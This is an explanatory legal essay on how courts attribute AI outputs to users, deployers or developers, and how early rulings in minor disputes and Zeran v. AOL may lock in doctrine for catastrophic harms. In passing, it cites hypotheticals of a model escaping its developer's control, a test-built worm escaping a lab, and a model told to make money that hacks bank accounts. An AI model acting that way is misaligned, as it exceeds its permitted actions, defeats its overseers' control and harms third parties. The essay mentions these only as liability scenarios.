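# How precedents from minor AI disputes may lock in doctrine for catastrophic harms

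## Who the law treats as acting when a model produces an output

When an AI model's output injures somebody, it is not obvious who acted. One person typed the instructions, a company offered the service, perhaps another company built the model, and no person wrote the output. Before a court can order anyone to pay, it usually has to decide that the output legally counts as the act of a particular person or company. This decision is called attribution.

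Judges in the United States, Germany, Canada and England have begun to decide who the law treats as acting when a model produces an output. Their cases concern song lyrics, invented accusations, an airline refund and the design of chatbots. Some involve a death and others a few hundred dollars, but none concerns an incident that killed dozens of people. Courts may still apply the same answers to such incidents, and attribution determines who has a reason to prevent a harm as well as who pays for it.

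### One accusation and the people behind it

Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot on a tenant-screening website whether a certain nurse has a criminal record. The chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted her in 2019 of stealing drugs from a hospital. The landlord turns her away and forwards the reply to two friends who also let flats. The website belongs to a small company that rents access to the model from a much larger company.

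The landlord is the user, the person who prompts the model. The model would not have made the accusation without his question, and he passed it on. But he did not choose the words, and he believed them. If he had asked for a convincing news report about the nurse's theft, he would look more like an author using the model as a tool.

The screening company is the deployer, the company that offers a model to others in a service. It gave landlords the chatbot to answer this kind of question, though none of its staff read the reply. The developer, the company that built the model, knew that such models invent facts but knew nothing about the nurse. Often one company is both developer and deployer. Sometimes more companies are involved, and Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider* lists companies that modify other firms' models among the possible defendants.

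A court may also decide that nobody acted in the sense the law requires, because no human formed the accusation. The nurse then bears the loss. This outcome is less surprising if, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues, it can become impossible to say whether an output came from the user's instruction, the system, or a fusion of the two.

Companies have tried to settle the matter by contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of service of generative AI providers and found that all of them made the user responsible for outputs and none accepted liability for them. Such terms may bind the landlord, but the nurse never agreed to them. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes the ordinary duty to take reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the duty does not depend on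 her agreement. For copyright, however, many of the same companies promise to cover their users' losses. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) cites OpenAI's promise, which lapses if, for instance, the user has modified the output.

Jurors' own instincts also affect who gets blamed. In an experiment with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that blame moved from the AI system to its user or to the victim. Users usually have less money than deployers, so a victim can win and still collect little. The study recommends joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. That rule would not help when the blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of the study's records.

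### Why the model is not a defendant

This list leaves out the AI system itself. Legal systems distinguish between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law and found that every ruling on the question had treated AI systems as objects. They compare AI systems to dogs, since a person bitten by a dog sues its owner. They also cite a 1984 case about defective baseball-pitching machines, in which a federal appeals court observed that "robots cannot be sued".

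Suing a model would also be impractical. It has no bank account or insurance, so a plaintiff who won a judgment against it would collect nothing. A corporation isn't human either, but it can be a defendant because the law lets it own property and act through people.

Legislatures could change this, but several have acted to prevent any change. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI by statute, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Kentucky bill would add that no one may use AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. These laws have little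 immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights or duties to lose, but they stop judges from recognising any later.

Some scholars want to keep open the option of legal personhood for AI. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers describes, argue that the law could hold advanced systems to account if they could own property and make contracts, because they would then have something to lose. Critics usually reply that companies would use such artificial persons to shed their own responsibility. The argument has no practical bearing on today's models. Alexander and colleagues, who favour personhood for some hypothetical future systems, would still treat current chatbots as objects, and they note that the serious proposals for reforming liability all move responsibility among existing people and companies.

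### The questions that courts ask instead

Courts decide who acted by answering a question specific to the body of law at issue, rather than by asking in the abstract.

- Who published the statement? In defamation law, publication is the communication of a statement to someone other than the person it concerns, and the nurse would have to show who communicated the accusation to the landlord. A public figure must also prove actual malice, meaning knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was.
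- Who made the copy? If a model reproduces a song lyric, US copyright law looks for volitional conduct, the act that makes someone the direct maker of a copy rather than the owner of the machine.
- Whose product was defective? A design defect is a flaw in how a product was designed that makes it unreasonably dangerous. On this approach the output is a symptom of something the company built, and nobody needs to have "said" it. Whether a chatbot is a product at all has no settled answer, and the National Law Review expects the point to reach appeal courts before the decade is out.
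- Whose legal agent was it? A legal agent is a person authorised to act for another, whose acts then count as the other's. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks over many steps. The shared word proves nothing, and a court still has to decide whether the company that put the software to work answers for it as it would for an employee.
- Who aided whom? Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, for example by inducing or aiding it. It needs another wrongdoer, in most AI cases the user.

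The answers need not agree. A company might escape as publisher of the accusation and still lose as the maker of a defective product.

A developer can be liable for negligence even if the law does not attribute the model's output to it, because it answers for its own carelessness, such as releasing a model without testing it. The dispute is then over whether the injury was foreseeable and whether there was a superseding cause, meaning a later act, often a crime by someone else, that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and expect states to disagree about AI misuse as they already disagree about gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

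### How much a ruling weighs

A later court must follow a binding precedent and may follow a persuasive one if convinced by it. Whether a ruling is binding depends first on the courts involved. American federal cases start before a single judge in a district court. The loser can go to a court of appeals, which covers several states, and a small number of cases continue to the Supreme Court. Each state also has its own court system. Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2025), a guide for law students, explains the resulting rules, known as stare decisis (Latin for standing by things decided). Roughly, a court must follow the courts above it in its own system and may ignore the rest.

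A trial court's ruling binds very little. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a leading treatise for the rule that a district judge's decision does not bind other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. Much of the American law on AI outputs still consists of trial court rulings.

Defamation, negligence and product liability are also mostly governed by state law, which varies from state to state. A federal judge hearing such a claim has to follow the state's highest court or, if that court has not ruled on the question, predict how it would rule. The state's courts are free to reject that prediction. American courts may find a German, Canadian or English ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

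A binding ruling binds lower courts only in its holding, the part needed for the result. *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority* (Schafer, 2018) explains that the remaining remarks, called dicta, do not bind them. A federal appeals court once wrote that an endangered Hawaiian bird "wings its way into federal court" as a plaintiff. When somebody later sued on behalf of whales and dolphins, the court explained that this line had been dictum.

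Judges rarely set aside an earlier court's statement as dictum. Klein (2013), in *Dicta, schmicta*, found that federal appeals courts meaningfully invoke the distinction between holding and dicta in about 1 case in 4,000, and district courts in about 1 in 2,000. These figures fit legal scholar Randy Kozel's observation that lower federal courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad pronouncements whether or not the result depended on them. They don't prove blind obedience, since many cases will have involved no troublesome dictum. Still, many lower courts could follow a high court's loose remark about who "speaks" through a chatbot.

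The stage of the case matters as much as the court. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, and the defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone, assuming the alleged facts are true. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the claim could succeed if the allegations hold up. Each side must then hand over evidence in discovery. After that, the judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, if no material fact is in dispute. The case can look very different by then. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe how discovery brings out a company's internal design deliberations, test data and early drafts of its safety language.

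The vast majority of viable tort claims, meaning claims for wrongful injury, settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A settlement sets no precedent, but it does not erase earlier rulings in the case. In *Camreta*, the Supreme Court restated its practice that a party who settles gives up the claim to have an adverse ruling set aside. An early opinion that let a case proceed can therefore remain the last ruling on a question that was never tried.

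### Catastrophic harm and the worry about small cases

Catastrophic harm means harm from one incident on the scale of dozens of deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. The scale comes from California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statutory term covers only certain kinds of incident:

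- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human";
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The phrase about a human is a neat piece of drafting, because it lets the legislature describe a crime without naming a criminal.

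New York and Illinois have adopted virtually identical definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's act on July 6, 2026. The act gives injured people no right to sue under it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, while the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion. Judges will still have to decide under older law who compensates the victims.

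The user's role differs across three scenarios from van der Merwe and colleagues. In the first, a worm that a model wrote during testing escapes from the developer's laboratory, and there is no outside user. In the second, an innocent user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal, who is probably poor, builds a worm using a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases under existing law, but they add that hardly any rulings on general-purpose models confirm this.

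The first cases to reach judgment are minor disputes that happened to arise early, over a lyric or a refund. A judge may explain the result in one of them with a general rule, such as that the user makes the output. Later judges have little else to cite, so they repeat the rule, and companies and insurers plan around it. If a model then helps a stranger release a pathogen, the rule makes the stranger liable, and the company that could have prevented the release owes nothing, even if the stranger is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award. This is path dependence, meaning that today's rule depends on the order in which earlier cases arose. Path dependence becomes lock-in when it is strong enough that the rule survives after courts would no longer choose it afresh. In *Camreta* the Supreme Court told judges to think hard "before turning small cases into large ones",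 though it was discussing constitutional claims against officials.

Courts could also lock in the opposite mistake, treating every output as the company's own act. A disaster might then produce damages far greater than the company's assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they consider "enormous".

The opposite view is that later courts and legislatures will depart from rules that do not fit. An article in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, describes product liability law as having adapted flexibly to new technology throughout its history. Its main example is *MacPherson v. Buick*, which ended the privity rule, under which people injured by a product could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with. Statutes can change the law faster, as when Congress set up a separate liability and insurance regime for civilian nuclear power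 in 1957. Little of the doctrine on AI is settled so far. Courts took more than a decade to work out the liability of search engines, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) predicts a similar wait for language models.

A slow start helps only if the catastrophe also comes late. If it comes early, the court will have little to work from beyond the lyric and refund cases. The privity rule is also a poor example for optimists to cite, because English judges laid it down in 1842, in a case about a broken mail coach, and *MacPherson* came 74 years later, in 1916.

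## How early rulings shape later ones

The privity rule survived the arrival of electricity, telephones and cars. Legal scholars and economists have described several ways an early case can last that long, but they have also collected evidence that many early cases do not.

Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, found that three kinds of path dependence identified in other disciplines all occur in the common law, which judges build up case by case. Economists describe increasing returns, where each decision for a rule makes the next court more likely to choose it. Biologists describe long periods of little change broken by bursts of change, each of which has to start from what already exists. Rational choice theorists describe sequencing, where the order in which questions are decided determines the answer even though nobody changes their mind.

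The order in which cases reach a court can change who is held responsible, even if the judges' opinions stay the same. Suppose the same three judges decide, over several cases, who should answer for a chatbot's output. Judge A would most prefer to hold the user responsible, then the deployer, then the developer. Judge B's order is deployer, developer, user, and Judge C's is developer, user, deployer. Each case offers only two candidates, and precedent rules out the one not chosen from then on. If the first case is between the user and the deployer, the court picks the user by two votes to one, then picks the developer over the user in a later case, so the developer ends up responsible. If the first case is between the deployer and the developer, the court picks the deployer, then picks the user over the deployer in the next case, so the user ends up responsible.

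Hathaway concludes that courts should consider loosening stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, limits this concern by arguing that very inefficient results tend to die out, and that chance mostly determines which of the tolerable ones survives.

### Judges generalise from the case in front of them

Common-law judges make rules while settling disputes. Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that having a real dispute before them may make judges less realistic, whereas the traditional defence of this method is that it keeps them realistic.

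A judge who announces a rule has to imagine the future cases it will cover while seeing only the present one. Psychologists have found that people overrate how typical a vivid example is, as when a recent hurricane changes how much insurance they buy for the next ten years. The first example also pulls later estimates towards it, even when people know about the bias. The judge also owes the parties a fair result, and the easiest rule to write is the one that delivers it, regardless of how that rule affects other people.

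Schauer's best example is the actual malice rule. The US Supreme Court had hardly considered defamation before *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In that case, a powerful Alabama official used a libel suit against a newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for one on public figures and libel. Forty years later, no other country had adopted the actual malice rule. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert witness blamed a manufacturer for the failure of a tyre that its owner had driven bald and repaired badly. The Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts, but it had no serious data on how common they are.

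These examples show that the distortion can happen but, as Schauer admits, not how often. He also does not claim that *Sullivan* was wrong. Legislatures react to vivid cases too, and sometimes name the statute after the victim. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, finds the warning about bias very persuasive but the verdict on the common law perhaps too severe. Rachlinski, also responding to Schauer, says that courts build law from the ground up, while legislatures build it from the top down.

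Early AI cases are likely to mislead judges, especially about scale. A dispute over an airline refund involves a small loss, an identifiable customer and a company that can easily pay, so "the company is responsible for its chatbot" and "the user should have checked" both seem like tolerable rules.

Schauer recommends that courts decide the first cases narrowly and put off making rules until they have seen more of the field. But even a narrow opinion needs a reason, which always covers more than one case, and lawyers then quote it. All 222 briefs filed in the Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 quoted an earlier decision of the Court. Early rulings can bind more broadly in some courts than in others. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, found that several state courts and one federal court of appeals treat any express ruling on an issue in the case as a holding,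 even if the result did not depend on it, so a remark that would be dictum elsewhere can bind lower courts there.

### Litigants choose which cases get decided

Judges can rule only on disputes that someone brings to court and the parties don't settle. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases over time. His later summary, *Afterword Explaining Litigation*, argues that the two groups litigate differently. A one-shotter needs the money now, while a repeat player, in the definition that *Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?* (1999) quotes, has low stakes in any one case and the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

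A repeat player can therefore care more about the rule than the result. *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?* describes how such players settle the cases likely to produce a bad verdict or a bad rule, often with little publicity, and "play for rules" in the others. Suppose a developer faces ten lawsuits over the same kind of output, and judges would reject its main argument in eight of them. It settles those eight and fights the other two. A later judge who looks up the question finds two rulings, both for the developer, and no sign of the eight settled cases.

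Schauer adds a selection effect that occurs even when no one litigates strategically. Parties mostly litigate and appeal when both think they might win. Once a court has laid down a clear rule, even a clearly wrong one, people it disfavors tend to drop their claims or settle for little, so courts seldom get the cases that would let them correct it. Any correction comes late, and the case that brings it may distort the law in turn.

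A company can steer the law this way only to a limited extent, because it cannot settle with a plaintiff who refuses, and some plaintiffs are repeat players themselves. A music publisher with thousands of songs cares about the copyright rule as much as any AI company does, while a person defamed by a chatbot usually sues only once. If that difference matters, copyright should produce more contested rulings than defamation.

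The evidence on repeat players is less clear than the theory. According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a large body of research finds that they are relatively successful, though much of it compares organisations with individuals. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert objects that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. An organisation may win more often because it has more money or stronger cases. Win rates are also weak evidence of whether the winners changed the rules.

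### When courts copy one another

A court may follow a non-binding earlier ruling because the earlier judge probably had good reasons. This is sensible for each court but can produce bad results across the courts as a whole. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) provides the standard model of this problem. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice, after seeing what others chose, is to copy them and ignore his or her own information.

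The model is easy to apply to courts, though it was not written for them. Suppose courts in different states face the same new question, such as whether a chatbot's deployer counts as the publisher of the chatbot's statements. There is one right answer, and at the outset yes and no are equally likely. Each court studies the question and forms a view that is right 70% of the time. The courts rule one after another, and each sees the earlier results but not the reasoning behind them. A court with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin.

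1. The first court follows its own view, so it is right 70% of the time.
2. The second court can infer the first court's view from its ruling. If its own view agrees, it rules the same way. If not, it has one view on each side and tosses the coin. Both courts therefore end up right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5%. Both end up wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5%. They split in the remaining 21% of cases.
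3. If the first two rulings agree, the third court follows them whatever it thinks. Even when its own view points the other way, the odds still favour the earlier rulings, at about 57%.
4. The third ruling therefore tells the fourth court nothing new. The fourth court is in the same position as the third, and so is every court after it.

If the first two courts split, the third decides as if it were the first. For courts that are right with probability *p*, the chance that the first two agree on the right rule is *p*(1 + *p*)/2, and the chance that they agree on the wrong one is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Splits rarely continue for long. If *p* is 70%, the chance that ten courts rule without starting a cascade is about 0.04%, and in the long run 24.7% of cascades are wrong.

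A court ruling alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and copying earlier rulings lowers that rate by only about five percentage points, however many courts do it. If eleven courts instead ruled independently, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Fifty consecutive rulings for the same side may contain no more information than the first two.

Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a cascade is fragile. Everybody is following a view that deserves little confidence, so modest new evidence can reverse it. In the example, a court that knew it was right 80% of the time should trust its own view even after fifty rulings the other way.

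The most important difference between real courts and this model is that courts publish their reasons. Talley (1999), in *Precedential Cascades*, argues that cascades of precedent arise only under very restrictive conditions, partly because a written opinion can pass on a judge's detailed information and doubts. Bikhchandani and colleagues' original model supports this, because in it a long enough run of contrary evidence would change everyone's mind if people could see each other's evidence as well as their choices. How much published reasons help depends on whether later judges read them closely, since a busy judge may note only that three courts have ruled the same way.

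Appeals can also correct mistaken early rulings, but not reliably. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2024 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, discusses work on this problem by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum. The US Supreme Court rarely takes up a question on which the lower courts agree, so a mistake they all share can escape review. *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (Bruhl, 2014) notes that the Court is rarely the first to consider a legal question and may find the lower courts' views persuasive when it does step in.

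Lower courts must follow binding precedent even when they are certain it is wrong, so new evidence doesn't weaken it as it would a cascade. The cascade model fits best where courts are free to disagree. That is still true of most American law on AI outputs, where trial judges are reading one another's opinions.

### Exceptions instead of reversals

Judges who dislike a precedent usually distinguish it, which means finding a difference between the old case and the new one that justifies another result. Suppose the first court says that the user is liable for whatever a chatbot produces. If a company in a later case ignored a hundred complaints about the same false statement, the judge can hold that the rule protects only companies that did not know about the problem, which leaves the first ruling in force but applies it to fewer cases.

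Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer modelled in 2007 how the law develops when judges distinguish new cases from old ones. As *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) summarises it, distinguishing keeps the knowledge in the old case and adds what the new one reveals, so the law becomes more precise and, on average, better. It does not necessarily reach the efficient rule, the one that gives people incentives to produce the greatest total benefit. Gennaioli and Shleifer's earlier working paper, *The Evolution of Precedent*, finds that if judges have personal biases and find changing precedent burdensome, the law arrives at efficient rules only under very special circumstances. *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* finds that rules did not generally become more efficient in torts, bankruptcy, patents or corporate law. It makes an exception for antitrust,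 which has a single goal and a single court in charge. AI liability has neither a single goal nor a single court, since most of it is state tort law.

The history of privity, the rule that only parties to a contract can sue over it, shows how slow the process can be. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver was left lame when his coach broke down. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, but the driver had no contract with Wright, so the English court rejected his claim. One judge, Lord Abinger, feared "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if people outside a contract could sue over it. The case concerned a promise to repair coaches, but later courts applied it to manufacturers of all kinds of goods, who sold through shops to people they never met.

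New York's highest court made an exception within ten years. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a supplier had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract, and the court let the woman who swallowed it sue him because the mistake put human life in imminent danger. For the next six decades, judges argued over what else was dangerous enough. They included a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn, but not a steam boiler that exploded and wrecked a neighbour's buildings. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), about a car wheel with rotten spokes, extended the manufacturer's duty to any product that would be dangerous if carelessly made. That ruling bound only New York. England's House of Lords reached much the same result in 1932, and Massachusetts did not follow until 1946.

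The exception for deadly products came first, and fairly quickly, so courts may also refuse to apply a rule from a refund dispute to a chemical attack. But courts could not make that exception until someone had been poisoned, and for decades afterwards nobody could say with confidence which manufacturers it covered. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know before a disaster which rule will apply.

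Precedent may also hide the need for change. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so they are less likely to notice that conditions have changed. For example, a judge in 1900 could decide a case about a factory-made product by citing one about a horse-drawn coach.

### What happened to one rule in 461 cases

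People remember privity because it lasted, which makes it a biased example. Niblett and colleagues instead collected every case they could find on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, a sample of 461 state appeal court decisions from 1970 to 2005. The rule bars tort claims for purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can if the water ruins the furniture.

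The courts applied the rule in about 63% of the cases. In nearly 25% they used an exception that most states accept, such as fraud, and in the remaining 12% they used an exception that courts elsewhere had rejected. Exceptions became rarer for roughly the first twenty years, and the law seemed to be settling, but then they became more common again. Niblett and colleagues remark that ten years earlier they would have reported that the law had converged.

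States also differed. Among those with the most cases, New York's courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California's in 53%. Colorado lets homeowners sue builders in tort for such losses, while neighbouring Utah rejected a nearly identical claim. Economic growth, the way states choose their judges and the judges' politics did not explain the differences. Sympathy may have played a part. Courts used the unusual exceptions in 18% of cases between a weak plaintiff and a strong defendant, such as a homeowner against a manufacturer, compared with 7% when both sides were strong.

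These findings count against a simple account of lock-in. In states with more than ten cases, courts were significantly more likely to use an unusual exception in their first ten decisions than in later ones, when they had more experience. Courts could also correct a ruling quickly. Florida's courts took one year to overrule a 1995 decision that had blocked a claim over misrepresented defects in a house.

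A court's prestige had a modest effect too. In *East River* (1986), a shipping case, the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the economic loss rule, though state courts did not have to follow it. Of the 68 later decisions in the sample that cited *East River*, 76% denied recovery, compared with 63% of the 310 that did not. This gap may overstate the ruling's influence, because Niblett and colleagues suspect that some judges cited the Supreme Court to justify a result they wanted anyway. Citations of *East River* declined from the early 1990s, and the ruling had no visible effect on how fast the states converged.

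The study has limits as a guide to AI. In all but 11 of the cases, the parties had a contract or could have made one, whereas the victims of an AI disaster would mostly be strangers to the company. The search also missed many older cases in which the court never named the rule. And as Niblett and colleagues acknowledge, states can disagree with each other even when each has a firmly settled rule. A bad rule locked in only in California would still matter a good deal, because many of the largest developers are there.

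### Signs of lock-in

Lock-in is hard to observe, because a court that follows an old rule may simply agree with it. The best evidence is an opinion in which a judge criticises the rule but applies it anyway. Such opinions are rare in a field this young, so detecting lock-in in AI cases requires more indirect tests.

- **Later citation.** A raw count can mislead, as *East River* shows. It matters more whether a court that was free to disagree adopted the rule as the reason for its result, and whether it took the rule from the holding or from a passing remark. Frequent distinguishing and dissent suggest that the question is still open. In the construction cases, 19% of decisions that used an unusual exception drew a dissent, against 9% of those that used an accepted one.
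- **Spread to other fields of law.** *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that the scope for change depends on how "embedded" a rule is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, suggests one way this could happen: a judge who respects a precedent takes what it stands for as true and adjusts other beliefs to fit. A judge who accepts from a copyright case that the user "makes" the output may then hesitate to say, in a defamation case, that the company publishes it. Schauer warns that the effects of a mistake can leak in this way beyond the reach of any later correction.
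- **Reliance in contracts and insurance.** Once companies have written a rule into their contracts and insurers have priced it into their policies, overturning it upsets bargains that people made in good faith, and courts count that as a reason to leave a precedent alone. Timing is important here. Providers' terms already make users responsible for outputs, so such a term is evidence of reliance only if the company changed it after a ruling and in line with it.
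- **Adoption in statutes.** A legislature that copies a judge-made rule into a statute takes it out of the judges' hands, and only another statute (or a constitutional challenge) can then remove it. A court's early reading of a statute can harden too if the legislature leaves it alone, as Congress largely did after *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first major ruling on websites' immunity for what their users post.

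## Zeran v. America Online: a hoax case that governed later terrorism suits

On April 25, 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" on a bulletin board of America Online (AOL), an early internet provider. The shirts carried tasteless slogans about the bombing, and the post told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from home and had nothing to do with the shirts. He complained to AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones kept appearing. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes by April 30. An Oklahoma City radio announcer then read the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call the number, and Zeran received death threats.

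Zeran sued AOL rather than the hoaxer, whom he said he could not identify because AOL kept poor records. He lost, and the ruling became the standard reading of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Courts later applied that reading to suits over shootings and terrorist attacks.

### The ruling that Congress overrode

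Congress passed Section 230 in response to a defamation case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which an anonymous user of the online service Prodigy had accused a brokerage of fraud. Under the traditional rules, a publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a libel in its pages without knowing it was there, while a distributor such as a bookseller is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. A New York trial judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it advertised its control over content and screened its bulletin boards. Under this reasoning, a service would have been safer from liability if it had never looked at its boards.

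The ruling bound no other court, and the parties settled within months. The brokerage's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud. Congress still responded to the ruling with what became Section 230. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, and it became law on February 8, 1996, less than nine months after the ruling.

Congress corrected *Stratton Oakmont* unusually quickly, so the case is good evidence that an early mistake need not last. But the circumstances were favourable. The losing side was a growing industry that could ask Congress for help, and the ruling discouraged companies from keeping indecent material away from children, which legislators wanted them to do. Zeran, an individual harassed by phone because of a hoax, had less to offer legislators.

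Under the statute's central provision, reprinted in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of anything "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it gives AI companies no defence in the copyright cases over song lyrics.

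### Why notice made no difference

Zeran argued that because Congress had used the word "publisher," it had left the liability of distributors intact. He had told AOL about the hoax, so in his view AOL was like a bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel. He did not claim that AOL should have read every message in advance.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five states from Maryland to South Carolina, rejected this reading for two reasons. The first was that defamation law treats everyone who passes on a libel as a publisher, including a bookseller, and the knowledge requirement only sets the standard of liability for one kind of publisher. Distributor liability was therefore "merely a subset" of the publisher liability that Congress had ruled out.

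The second reason was practical. If a complaint could make AOL liable, AOL would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgment, and it carried far too many messages to do that. It would be safer to delete whatever anyone complained about, so people could silence their critics by complaining. A company that screened its boards would also learn of more libels and so face more liability, which was the problem Congress had set out to fix.

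Zeran's reading had some support, since *Stratton Oakmont* had just distinguished publishers from distributors and Congress was responding to that case. The court also ruled more broadly than it had to. It disposed of Zeran's negligence claims by describing them as indistinguishable from an ordinary defamation action, but it also wrote that Section 230 bars "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from its users. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticizes the opinion as more sweeping and less careful than the trial judge's. AOL won on the pleadings, the two sides' opening papers, before anyone had gathered evidence.

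### From T-shirts to massacres

The phrase about any cause of action mattered more in later cases than the facts of the hoax. In 2001 the Florida Supreme Court considered whether AOL could be liable in negligence for distributing child pornography in breach of state criminal statutes. Its opinion, reproduced by the legal website Hall Approved, found *Zeran* persuasive and held that Section 230 barred the claim. *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (Ballon, 2017) observed that by 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed such a case in barely a sentence.

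*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) involved a similar hoax that put its victim in more danger. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up false profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace for sex, telling some of them that Herrick would pretend to resist. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. He sued over the app's design, saying that it lacked ordinary ways to block an abuser. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that Section 230 barred those claims because they rested on what another user had posted. The court ruled by summary order, which does not bind later panels.

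Four months later the same court issued a binding decision in *Force v. Facebook*. American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and relatives of the dead, sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that it had given Hamas a platform and that its algorithms had introduced Hamas to sympathisers. In a passage quoted in Proskauer's *Facebook Shielded by CDA Immunity Against Federal Claims*, the majority reasoned that publishing has always brought readers and material together and that doing so by algorithm is still publishing.

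Chief Judge Katzmann dissented on this point in *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (Katzmann, 2019). He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you and another author have written, decides that the two of you would get along, and phones you with the other author's contact details. Nobody would call the acquaintance the publisher of that author's books, because the introduction is his own act, and Katzmann thought the same of Facebook's suggestions. He wrote that "the Internet has outgrown its swaddling clothes" (quoted in The Algemeiner, *Facebook Defeats Appeal in US Claiming It Aided Hamas Attacks in Israel*, 2019) and asked whether the rules of its infancy should still apply.

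*Gonzalez v. Google* concerned the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people and so count as catastrophic harm. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student who was killed, alleged that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the ruling but wrote that she would have decided otherwise if the court's own precedent had not bound her. Opinions like hers are the best evidence of lock-in, although the precedent that bound her was a 2019 case about a drug death, not *Zeran*.

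The Supreme Court took the case, and Justice Elena Kagan remarked at the hearing that the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet". In May 2023 the Court sent the case back in an unsigned three-page opinion without interpreting Section 230. It had just rejected very similar claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* because the companies had not knowingly helped the attackers, so the Gonzalez family would probably lose however the Court read the statute.

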